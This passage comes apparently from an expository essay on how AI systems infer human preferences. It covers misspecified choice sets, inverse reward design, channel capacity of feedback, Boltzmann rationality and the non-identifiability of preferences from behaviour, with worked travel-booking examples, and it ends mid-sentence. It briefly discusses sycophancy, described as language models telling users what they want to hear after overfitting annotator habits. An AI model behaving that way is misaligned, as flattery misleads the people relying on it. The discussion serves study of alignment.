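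The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the mistaken estimate often led to the same route as the correct one. The average in the last row is 2.06 because of a few very bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In such cases, the person's signal is the worst option in the choice set the robot assumes, so the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

The same reversal can happen to a traveller who cares about price. Only two trips are left, both fast, at €90 and €110, and she takes the one at €90. Suppose that someone who cares about price would score a slow €40 trip at 1, the €90 trip at 0.3 and the €110 trip at 0, while someone who cares about speed would score each fast trip at 1 and the slow one at 0. With β at 2 and even prior odds, the system's conclusion depends on what it thinks she could have booked:

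| Assumed choice set | Probability of "price" |
|---|---|
| €90 fast, €110 fast (correct) | 0.56 |
| €90 fast, €40 slow | 0.18 |
| €90 fast, €110 fast, €40 slow | 0.28 |

In the second row, the system assumes that she turned down a much cheaper trip but doesn't account for the more expensive one she also turned down. Restoring the €110 trip reduces the error, so Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to err towards assuming a large choice set. But the last row is still far from the correct answer, so assuming a large set works less well than finding out what was available.

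They also prove that regret averages zero if the person would send the same signal from either of two choice sets and the designer is as likely to mistake the first for the second as the second for the first. Each harmful mistake is then offset by an equally helpful one. Designers cannot count on the two mistakes being equally likely. For example, a booking site's records list every trip on the page, but a tired traveller may read only the top few, so a system that relies on those records will mostly err in one direction.

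In another experiment, Freedman and colleagues replaced the random choice sets with a plausible human bias. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal square, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to finish. The robot treated the goal as one feature of the grid among several, so it assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava but does not end at the goal. This small mistake produced a regret of 0.67. These results all come from simulated people in very simple worlds, so they show which errors can be dangerous but not how often real systems make them.

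Designers can avoid some of these errors by showing people the options, as in a comparison, and recording what was on the screen. But this limits what people can express. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the size of the choice set as a trade-off. A larger set may be more informative, because choosing the best of many options rules out more alternatives, but it may also make answers more variable. With a small set, people may feel they lack control over what they can convey.

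### Reading a written objective as evidence

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model treats any attribute that its objective leaves out as worthless. The earlier paper *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that draws a more cautious conclusion. People write an objective with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. The objective is therefore good evidence of what they want in those situations, but provides little evidence about anything the situations did not contain. The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write an objective if it leads to behaviour that scores well on her true reward function in the situations she had in mind.

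*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing an objective for a flight-booking system. She likes low prices but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first objective mentions only price, and the system picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the system picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the system never picked one by mistake, and it books one the next time she travels.

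Suppose that none of the flights in her test was overnight. At first, the system considers it equally likely that she would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight and that she doesn't mind them. Her objective works equally well in the test either way, so a system using inverse reward design still considers the two equally likely after reading it. A system that took the objective literally would be certain that she doesn't mind.

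Uncertainty alone doesn't protect Alice, however. Suppose the system must now choose between a $5 overnight flight and a $7 daytime one, both nonstop. It expects the inconvenience of flying at night to cost her $1.50 on average, so it treats the overnight flight as costing $6.50 and still books it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot plan for the worst reward function it considers plausible. In the worst case, the overnight flight is equivalent to $8, so the system books the daytime one. If Alice doesn't mind flying at night, this caution costs her $2.

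"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on a simulated robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her test map has only dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava. If it follows the objective literally, it may drive straight through. With inverse reward design, it recognises that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test map, so it goes around. The method avoided lava reliably when the robot could identify lava as a separate terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. It did worse when software first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the objective scored those labels. The robot then had to find a weighting of the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the labels, which made it harder to work out where the objective was unreliable.

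The method cannot distinguish harmful novelties from welcome ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also requires information about which situations the designer had in mind, and it assumes that her mistakes are random, although people who write objectives may well make systematic ones.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers supply more evidence by writing a separate objective for each of several situations, which the system then combines. Mindermann and colleagues instead restrict the choice set. If Alice can write any objective, she will write one that leads to the best flight, and the system learns nothing about how she ranks the others. Their system offers her two objectives, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks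 the second, which reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. In simulations, after as few as five questions, each offering a small, randomly chosen set of objectives, the system behaved better in new situations than it did after an unrestricted choice.

### How a wrong description shows itself

A system can easily detect a wrong choice set if the person does something outside it. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the system then fall back on a safe default behaviour. If the person never does so, the error may go unnoticed, as it did after the three sold-out trips, until another kind of signal conflicts with the estimate.

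*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a conflict between two channels. A woman says that she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. A system that learns from her words infers that an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, and a system that learns from her purchases infers the reverse. Both systems assign high confidence to their conclusions, so at least one must have a wrong description of its channel. She may have said what she thought would impress people, or perhaps the short flights were sold out.

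The usual way to combine signals is to multiply their probabilities under each reward function, which assumes that every description is correct. Suppose the traveller has bought three cheap trips and then says that she wants the fastest one. The system uses a β of 2 for her purchases and 5 for her statements, which it considers more reliable. The probability of this combination is 0.0046 if she cares about price and 0.0017 if she cares about speed. Neither explanation fits. If she had asked for the cheapest trip instead, the probability under "price" would have been 0.68. But once the two figures are rescaled to add up to one, "price" has a probability of 0.73, which looks like an ordinary, mildly uncertain estimate. A designer can find the conflict by checking the probabilities before the system rescales them.

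Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend that the system become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method considers reward functions that lead to a mixture of the behaviours the two sources favour. They prove that acting on any of these functions is at least as good, by the person's true reward function, as following the worse of the two sources. In a simulated kitchen, one source favoured cake and the other favoured toast. Both require dough, so the desired behaviour was to make dough and then wait. The method usually did this, but sometimes it did nothing.

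The method relies on the sources where they agree, so it does not protect against an error they share. If the traveller's purchases and her ratings both come from a page that never showed the fast trips, both will indicate that she prefers cheap ones. To catch that error, someone has to check what the page showed her.

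## Counting the information a channel carries

A traveller who books the only trip left reveals nothing about her preferences, yet a system that models the booking as a choice becomes more confident in its estimate of them. Because confidence can rise without any new information, a designer needs a separate way to measure information. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides one.

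### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain the system is about what the person wants. Suppose the system has a list of preference profiles, each a full description of what she might want, and gives each profile u a probability p(u). The entropy is

H(U) = Σ p(u) · log₂(1/p(u))

The term log₂(1/p(u)) is the surprise of learning that u is the right profile. It is 1 bit if u had probability 1/2 and 2 bits if u had probability 1/4. Entropy is the average surprise, so two equally likely profiles have an entropy of 1 bit, eight have 3 bits and 1,000 have 9.97 bits.

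Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal Y reduces this uncertainty:

I(U; Y) = H(U) − H(U | Y)

The last term is the average entropy that remains after the signal arrives. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to care about speed or price, and picks the trip that suits her 88% of the time. Before she chooses, the entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards, the system assigns 88% probability to the preference that matches her choice, which leaves 0.53 bits, so her choice conveyed 0.47 bits. If the fast trip was sold out, the mutual information is zero, but a system that assumed both trips were available would still count 0.47 bits.

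Capacity is the largest mutual information that the channel can deliver per use, given the best possible choice of what to send through it. For a comparison between two options that the person gets wrong with probability e, it is

C = 1 − [e · log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) · log₂(1/(1 − e))]

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the errors. If 25% of answers are wrong, it comes to 0.81, so an answer carries at most 0.19 bits. About four-fifths of the information is lost because nothing identifies which answers are wrong. At 50% errors, the answers carry no information. At 100%, each carries a full bit again, provided the system interprets every tap as marking the option she likes less. If it instead interprets the taps as her preferences, it will learn the reverse of what she wants.

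### How many answers it takes

Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely profiles takes ten error-free answers, because each well-chosen question can halve the list and ten halvings can separate 1,024 profiles. When people make mistakes, dividing the entropy by the capacity gives the smallest number of answers that could settle the matter:

| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed, at least |
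|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 |

To get close to these minimums, the designer has to choose questions so that later answers reveal errors in earlier ones. A simpler method is to repeat each of the ten questions and take the majority answer. If 25% of answers are wrong, this takes 23 repetitions of each question, or 230 answers, to find the right profile 95% of the time. Repetition is wasteful because the answers carry overlapping information. Three answers to the same question carry a total of 0.45 bits, while three answers to different questions can carry 0.57.

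Questions with more options can be more efficient. If the traveller chooses among four trips, still gets it right 75% of the time and spreads her mistakes evenly over the other three, each answer can carry 0.79 bits, and the minimum falls from 53 answers to 13. Even if the longer list confuses her and she is right only half the time, each answer can carry 0.21 bits, slightly more than a comparison.

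All these counts assume that mistakes are independent of each other. If the traveller misreads the same icon on every page, the channel carries less information than the formula gives. A designer also cannot infer the error rate from disagreement among raters, because people with different preferences would disagree even if none of them made a mistake.

### Prior knowledge in place of signals

The system needs fewer answers on average if it already has a good guess. Suppose it gives one profile a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 999. The favourite has a surprise of 1 bit and each of the others a surprise of 10.96 bits, so the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10.96, or 5.98 bits. When 25% of answers are wrong, the minimum falls from 53 answers to an average of about 32.

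This saving is an average over right and wrong guesses. A person with one of the other 999 profiles has to supply 10.96 bits, one more than if the system had started with no favourite. This extra amount grows with the system's confidence. If the system is 99.9% sure of the favourite, it calculates that only 0.02 bits remain and has almost no reason to ask anything. A person it has misjudged would need to supply 19.9 bits, which takes about 106 answers at the same error rate.

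Language models get their prior knowledge from text. If a model already knows eight equally common types of traveller in detail, a traveller can identify her type with three bits, and the model can fill in hundreds of details she never had to send. People supplied that prior knowledge too, but they wrote the text for other purposes, so using it is much cheaper than paying annotators to answer questions. The model fills in what is typical of her type, so it will be wrong wherever she is unusual.

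### Whether more labels can help

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), a preprint by a single independent researcher, argues that collecting more signals through a noisy channel cannot by itself reduce error below a certain level. The paper divides the channel into two stages. A person's values first become judgements, limited by her attention and memory, and those judgements then become signals, limited by what the interface lets her express. By the data processing inequality, a standard result, no later step can restore information lost in an earlier one. The whole channel therefore carries no more information than its narrower stage, which Cao expects will usually be the judgement stage.

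To turn capacity into error, Cao uses Fano's inequality, another standard result. It applies to M equally likely profiles, each of which calls for a different action. If acting on the wrong profile costs at least L, the average loss is at least

L · (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

or zero if that is negative. Here C is the capacity in bits. With 1,024 profiles, log₂ M is 10. If a wrong action costs 1 and the channel carries 5 bits, the loss is at least 1 − 6/10, or 0.4, so the system acts on the wrong profile at least 40% of the time. To get the error down to 10%, the channel would have to carry at least 8 bits. With about a million profiles it would have to carry 17, which is why Cao concludes that systems serving many people with different values need channels of higher capacity.

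The actual error can be far above this minimum, so designers cannot predict it from the capacity alone. A signal that reliably narrows the 1,024 profiles to 32 carries 5 bits, but a system that must guess among those 32 will be wrong 97% of the time. A signal that indicates the right profile 60% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise also carries about 5 bits, but the system is wrong only 40% of the time.

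Cao notes that dataset size does not appear in the formula and infers that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk." The formula supports this inference in the setting Cao defines, where the system receives only one signal about each target. But developers usually collect many signals about the same preferences. If one person with one profile sends two independent signals of 5 bits each, the signals can together carry 10 bits, and the minimum error drops to zero.

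Whether more signals help depends on where the information was lost. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the person gets it wrong with probability 25%. In one case she makes a fresh slip each time, for example by tapping the wrong button. In the other, she misjudged the matter once, before giving any answer, and repeats the same view every time. The table shows how often the majority of her answers is wrong:

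| Times asked | Fresh slips | One lasting misjudgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 16% | 25% |
| 9 | 5% | 25% |
| 23 | 0.5% | 25% |

Cao's limit does apply to the last column. If the traveller has never considered how noisy a street is at night, repeating the question won't reveal how much she minds. But a different question, such as one that comes with a recording of the noise, might make her consider it. The information is permanently lost only if no question the designer can ask would prompt her to form the missing judgement. Repeating a question will expose mistakes that vary from one answer to the next, but consistent answers don't show that the judgement behind them was sound.

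Cao also suggests an explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Once training has extracted all the useful information in the signals, further training can only fit the channel's own regularities, such as annotators' habit of giving higher ratings to responses that agree with them. This mechanism is plausible and fits the overoptimisation that other researchers have observed. Testing it would require measuring the capacity of a real channel and checking whether sycophancy begins when training reaches that capacity. Cao lists such measurement as future work.

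### The cost of reaching agreement

The simplest case is one person with one profile and a system that receives messages. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N agents, including both people and AI systems, who have to agree about M tasks. Each task has an objective that scores every possible state of the task between 0 and 1. The agents have different information about the state, so they expect different scores. They exchange messages until, on every task, the expected scores of every pair of agents differ by at most ε, with a small permitted probability of failure, δ.

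Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and some starting beliefs, every possible procedure needs at least

Ω(M · N² · log(1/ε)) bits

The symbol Ω means that the true number is at least some constant times this expression, so the formula shows how the minimum amount of communication grows but not how large it is. Doubling the number of tasks doubles this minimum. Going from two agents to ten multiplies it by 25, because the number of pairs that have to agree grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Greater precision adds less, because stating a number to within ε means picking one of about 1/ε possibilities, which takes about log(1/ε) bits. Tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore only doubles the minimum.

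The proof assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, exchange messages without noise and know how one another's knowledge is structured. Nayebi chose these favourable conditions deliberately, because if even these agents need a certain amount of communication, real people will need at least as much. But the result concerns the worst case. Some sets of objectives require this much communication, but the proof doesn't establish whether human values are among them. If a traveller who likes quiet hotels also likes quiet restaurants, what she says about one is evidence about the other, and M tasks may require much less than M times as much communication as one.

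The agents may start with different beliefs, and Nayebi measures how far apart these are by a distance, ν, which is zero if they share a common prior. For a narrower class of procedures, in which each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first establish a common prior, the minimum becomes

Ω(M · N² · (D · ν + log(1/ε)))

where D is the number of possible states in the smallest task. With a million states and a distance of 0.5, D · ν is 500,000, while log₂(1/ε) at a precision of 0.01 is only 6.6. Nearly all the cost then comes from the difference in starting beliefs. Reducing the distance to 0.001 cuts D · ν to 1,000.

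Agents with limited computing power face a different difficulty when their beliefs are close, because they have to learn about one another by sampling. If two agents differ only over something very rare, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can send a useful message, where ν is the distance between their beliefs. At a distance of one in a million, that is about a million samples. So a system that already shares most of our beliefs needs few bits to settle the remaining differences, but finding those differences may take many samples.

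Nayebi also shows that agreement is always achievable for ideal agents, within a number of messages proportional to

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε² · δ²)

For the narrower class of procedures, the first term resembles the minimum, and Nayebi describes the bounds as closely matching, up to a polynomial remainder. That remainder can be large. With two agents, one task, and ε and δ both equal to 0.1, it is 1.28 million, while the general minimum is about 13, ignoring constants. The amount of communication actually required could be almost anywhere between the two.

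Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends that people agree on a small set of objectives, delegate others or disclose them gradually, and focus their checks on the situations where safety is most at stake. This advice is sensible, but the formula alone doesn't establish that encoding the full set is intractable. The communication required grows in proportion to the number of objectives, M, so a hundred values require a hundred times as much as one. It becomes unmanageable if the number of separate objectives is astronomical, for example because every state of the world needs its own objective. We would have to study people, rather than communication theory, to learn whether human values are that fragmented.

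### When sender and receiver draw different distinctions

Nayebi's agents can all represent the same states, but a person and an AI system may not be able to. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026), also a single-author preprint, studies a sender and a receiver with different amounts of memory. Rate-distortion theory describes how many bits a message needs if the receiver may reconstruct it with some error. The list of possible messages is normally taken as given, but Nixon derives it from each agent's memory limit, by treating two histories as the same for an agent if no strategy that fits in its memory could tell them apart.

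In a small example, the sender distinguishes five kinds of situation and the receiver only two, so at least one of the receiver's kinds must contain three or more of the sender's. A one-bit message can separate only two of these, so the receiver will sometimes treat alike two situations that the sender wants handled differently. If all the sender's kinds are equally common, the critical rate is the difference between the base-2 logarithms of the two counts, here log₂ 5 − log₂ 2, or 1.32 bits per step, which Nixon rounds up to 2. In a larger example, a sender with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 kinds of history and a receiver with a single state distinguishes 289, which gives a critical rate of 1.43 bits.

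Below the critical rate, no code can reduce the misunderstanding past a fixed level. Above it, Nixon proves that errors can shrink exponentially with the length of the exchange, but only if messages go one way and each situation is independent of the last. The required rate is lower when some situations are much more common than others, by a factor of up to 19 in one test. The tests used simulated decision problems, and nobody knows how many memory states would represent a person.

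Nixon's table of applications lists the AI system as the sender and the person as the receiver, so the result applies most directly to a system that has to explain its plans. In value alignment, however, the person is usually the sender. If the system distinguishes 781 kinds of plan and the person distinguishes 289, her signals cannot rank plans that look the same to her. More bits per signal would not help, because she has no preference between those plans until someone shows her how they differ.

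### Whether human bandwidth is the bottleneck

Some engineers think people have far richer thoughts than their bodies can express through speech or typing, and that a brain-computer interface, a device that reads or stimulates neural activity directly, would let them convey much more. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, attributes this view to Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, which hopes to increase the bandwidth between people and machines and achieve a symbiosis with AI. Facebook once planned a system for fast typing "directly from the brain".

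If the vision is right, it matters for alignment because a wide enough channel might spare people from having to list everything they care about. They cannot make a complete list, which is partly why omissions do damage. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a survey by Zheng and Meister, provides the evidence against the vision. As Jiang reports, it estimates information rates for typing, movement, perception and memory, and finds that people manage roughly 10 bits per second in all of them. The estimate counts only what changes the outcome of the task. For typing, it multiplies the number of characters per second by the entropy of each character, so ten characters a second at one bit each would give 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder adds nothing because the text stays the same.

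If people also form intentions at that speed, extra electrodes will not make communication much faster. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink implant with very many channels might be about as fast as a phone call. Jiang is more cautious because the measurements all come from people acting through their bodies. They do not rule out that the brain forms plans faster than this, and nobody has measured how fast it does so. Jiang expects real gains at first from bypassing damaged nerves, correcting errors and predicting intended words, followed by diminishing returns.

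Part of the reason is that a decoded brain state is not yet something the person has expressed. Several candidate words may be active in the language system at once, and someone may prepare a movement and then cancel it. Jiang therefore argues that the user must select and confirm what the device decodes before it counts as communication, and this step again happens at human speed. Without confirmation, a reaction is an uncertain guide to what the person values. An implant might detect that the traveller is drawn to a photograph of a rooftop bar, although she would reject the hotel on reflection. A system could treat the reaction as weak evidence of her tastes, but if it treated the reaction as an instruction, she would get a hotel she does not want.

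For today's systems, the bottleneck appears to be the form of feedback. Suppose an annotator takes 20 seconds over each comparison and gets 25% of them wrong. The channel then carries less than 0.01 bits per second, about a thousandth of the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate people can produce. The 53 comparisons needed to single out one of 1,000 profiles would take her almost 18 minutes, while at 10 bits per second the same information would take one second. These figures overstate the advantage of typing, because not every bit she types would concern her preferences. Even so, designers could gain far more by letting people use sentences than by giving them implants, as long as the system can interpret the sentences.

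According to Jiang, one reason sentences can convey so much at such a low rate is that two speakers share a language, a history and a situation, so a few words are enough to update what they already have in common. The traveller who writes "like last time, but quieter" sends very few bits, and only a system that remembers the last trip can use them.

### Whether the bits concern what matters

Entropy depends on how probable outcomes are, not on how much they matter. Suppose 5% of travellers need step-free access. Learning whether a traveller needs it provides only 0.29 bits on average, while learning her favourite among 256 equally popular colour schemes provides 8 bits. Suppose also that a room she cannot enter is a loss of 100 to her, and the wrong colours a loss of at most 2. A system that books ordinary rooms without asking about access then causes an average loss of 5 per traveller,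 while one that never asks about colours causes a loss of at most 2. A designer maximising the information per question would ask about the colours.

The amount of information needed also depends on the decision. If only two trips are on offer, the traveller can identify the better one with a single bit, and the system can remain uncertain about nearly everything else in her profile. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies this in games where two agents see different parts of a situation, have the same interests and must get a third party to take a good action. The paper counts the bits needed to reach a given level of utility, which can be far fewer than it would take to describe everything the agents saw.

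Finding such a short exchange can be difficult. If some procedure achieves the target with k bits, Bedaywi and colleagues can find, in reasonable time, a procedure that does nearly as well, but the length of its messages may grow exponentially with k. They prove that no fast method can always find a perfect procedure that avoids this growth unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The message length in their method doesn't depend on how many things the agents might have observed, so a complicated world doesn't by itself require long messages.

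They also show that agreement is a poor measure of success. In some of their games, the agents agree on the best action from the start, stop talking and achieve almost nothing. If the ideal exchange would take 10 bits, their utility can be as low as 1/32 out of a maximum of 1. Nayebi's criterion concerns expected scores instead of actions, but it has a similar weakness, because agents can share an expectation while all missing the same fact. These games assume that everyone wants the same outcome. When interests conflict, a person may have reason to reveal less than the channel could carry.

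A count can also be wrong because the list of profiles is incomplete. The booking system that records only price and distance can reduce its entropy to nearly zero and still not represent quiet at all. To detect this, a designer can hold back some of the person's choices, have the system predict them and record the average surprise, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the system gave to the choice she made. The system that became 88% sure of "price" after a sold-out booking would average 1.62 bits of surprise if half of such travellers then said their priority was speed. A system that had learned nothing and answered 50–50 would average 1 bit, so what was counted as information made the predictions worse. The test works only if the held-back choices involve the missing attribute, so some of them have to come from situations the designer did not have in mind when drawing up the list.

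The most valuable message may be very short. The designers of the recommender system could name two of four attributes in their objective. If each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the right one to raise next, telling the system which pair to raise takes 2.58 bits. With 100 attributes, it would take 12.3 bits, which a person could type in a couple of seconds. The designers' difficulty was knowing which pair to name, so a faster channel would only have delivered the same incomplete objective sooner.

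## Separating preferences from errors of judgement

A faster channel would also carry more of people's mistakes. If a traveller books the hotel on the main square, she may like being in the centre, or she may have underestimated how much the noise would bother her. The booking looks the same either way, so the system needs a model of the person to tell the two cases apart. What it can learn depends on how much of that model it can assume.

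### When the system knows how people err

In the most favourable case, the person follows the Boltzmann model, the system knows her β, and she sees everything that matters about the options. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons then determine the return, G, of every possible course of behaviour, up to a constant added to every return. The return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted.

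The reason is that the Boltzmann model ties the odds of each choice to the difference in return:

ln(odds of choosing A over B) = β · (G(A) − G(B))

By repeating a comparison often enough, the system can measure the odds to any desired precision. Dividing the logarithm of the odds by β then gives the difference in return. Suppose β is 2 and the traveller picks a guesthouse over a hotel 88% of the time. The odds are about 7.4 to 1 and their logarithm is 2, so the guesthouse is worth 1 more to her than the hotel. If she picks the hotel over a hostel 73% of the time, the logarithm is 1 and the hotel is worth 0.5 more than the hostel. With the hostel at 0, the hotel scores 0.5 and the guesthouse 1.5. Scoring the hostel 10 instead would add 10 to every plan, so the best plan would stay the same.

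These figures also provide a check on the model. Because the logarithms add, the model predicts that the traveller will pick the guesthouse over the hostel 95% of the time. If she does so only 80% of the time, she doesn't follow a Boltzmann model with a single β.

A person who never made mistakes would reveal less about how strongly she prefers one option to another. Suppose the traveller ranks a villa above the guesthouse and the guesthouse above the hostel, and the system must choose between a guaranteed stay at the guesthouse and a lottery with equal chances of the villa and the hostel. If the three are worth 10, 9 and 0 to her, the guesthouse is better, but if they are worth 10, 1 and 0, the lottery is. Error-free choices among the three would be the same in both cases, so the system couldn't use them to decide. Boltzmann errors reveal the size of the gaps because people pick the worse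 of two options more often when the two are close in value. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps.

Demonstrations reveal less about preferences than comparisons do, because a demonstrator chooses an action and not its outcome. Suppose the traveller regularly takes a ferry that is on time on 80% of days, and her choices imply that the crossing is worth 8 to her on average. She may value a punctual crossing at 10 and a late one at 0, or a punctual one at 7.5 and a late one at 10 because she enjoys the extra time at sea. The difference doesn't matter on this route, but on one where the ferry is always late, the crossing is worth 0 under the first reward function and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations can leave the average reward of an action completely undetermined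 wherever the probabilities in a new environment differ from those in the old one. Comparisons of finished trips remove this ambiguity, because the traveller can compare a late crossing with a punctual one.

### What an unknown β takes away

If β is unknown but the same for every question, the system learns only the product of β and each difference in return. The 88% could come from a β of 2 and a difference of 1, or from a β of 1 and a difference of 2. The best plan is the same either way, even when outcomes are uncertain, because multiplying every return by the same positive number preserves the ranking of plans.

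The system loses the scale of its estimate, which it needs when it weighs the estimate against something else. In RLHF, for example, training divides the reward by the penalty λ. A developer who assumes half the true β will double every estimated difference in reward, which has the same effect as halving λ.

A β that varies between questions can change which plan looks best. Suppose photographs make hotels easy to compare, with a β of 2, while a confusing timetable gives flights a β of 0.5. The traveller picks the better hotel 77% of the time and the better flight 73% of the time. If a system assumes a β of 1 for both choices, it values the better hotel at 1.2 and the better flight at 1. If she can afford only one upgrade, it buys the hotel. With the correct β for each, the hotel is worth 0.6 and the flight 2, so it would buy the flight.

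The formula also works with a negative β. A person with a β of −2 usually picks the option she likes less, so if she picks the guesthouse 88% of the time, the hotel must be worth 1 more to her. This explanation fits the comparisons exactly as well as the ordinary one, although it sounds absurd.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The system observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. The paper even gives the system her behaviour in every possible situation, so further observation cannot help.

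A traveller who always books the guesthouse on the side street fits at least four descriptions:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Quiet | She picks what she wants most |
| Noise | She picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She books guesthouses whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She takes whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

The second row negates both the planner and the reward function in the first. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner, −p, which responds to a reward function as p would respond to its negative. If −p receives −R, the two minus signs cancel, and it behaves as p does with R. A rational person with reward R and an anti-rational person with reward −R therefore act identically in every situation, but a system that serves one of them well will do as badly as possible for the other.

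The third row leads to the stronger result that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour that the system observed. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system decides to do, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible.

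Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, even though anti-rational people sound contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The pairs in the last two rows of the table come close to this minimum, because a few instructions can build either of them from the behaviour. The mirror image is about as short as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

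They expect the realistic explanation to be longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce that difference. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about across cultures and sometimes with themselves. This part of the argument is a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, the realistic explanation can at best be about as short as the empty ones.

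Armstrong and Mindermann count two explanations as roughly equal in simplicity if their lengths differ by less than some constant. The usual simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a gap of ten bits would favour the shorter explanation by about 1,000 to 1. The rule might therefore favour either a person or her mirror image. But there is no reason to expect it to favour the correct one, since an instruction to maximise is about as long as an instruction to minimise.

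### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the system needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that it cannot learn by observing them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Because people often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions. They hope that researchers can find a minimal set.

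The weakest useful assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the interpretation that a person has the opposite preferences and consistently chooses against them. The Boltzmann model adds a precise formula for how likely each error is. Jeon and colleagues defend it as the description of imperfect choice that assumes the least. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong, because people also make systematic errors, and a repeated mistake will look like a preference.

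Other researchers model a specific bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, for example, have a system infer a person's preferences together with a tendency such as short-sightedness. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from demonstrations of similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues found this difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Another proposal is to treat biases as the best use of limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard in practice and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

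The system could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the tens. The system could distinguish these opposite goals by looking at her estimate of her chance of winning. If she calls when it is above one half, she wants the money, and if she calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose. If Alice is human, someone would first have to establish which brain activity represents that estimate, which requires further assumptions.

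The choice of assumption affects what counts as manipulation. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, a system may conclude that they like it. But the purchases are equally consistent with the advertisement having overridden what people want.

### Estimating β from known goals

If the system cannot infer the planner and the reward function together, a designer can fix one of them. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) give people a goal that the system already knows, observe how well they pursue it, and choose the value of the rationality parameter β that best explains their choices. The system then uses this β to learn unknown goals. Each type of feedback gets its own β, because someone who struggles to demonstrate a task may still compare two attempts accurately.

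Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people who crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had a different reward. Four known goals, with five signals for each, were enough to estimate β with an average error of 0.05 to 0.06 for demonstrations, comparisons and the off-switch. When the simulated people were very unreliable, using the fitted β led to much better behaviour than using the common default of 1.

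Getting β too high does more harm than getting it too low. Suppose the traveller cares about price and her true β is 0.5, so she picks the cheap trip over the fast one only 62% of the time. The table shows how a system that starts with even odds fares after one choice, measured by its average surprise in bits. With a β of 0, it ignores her choice:

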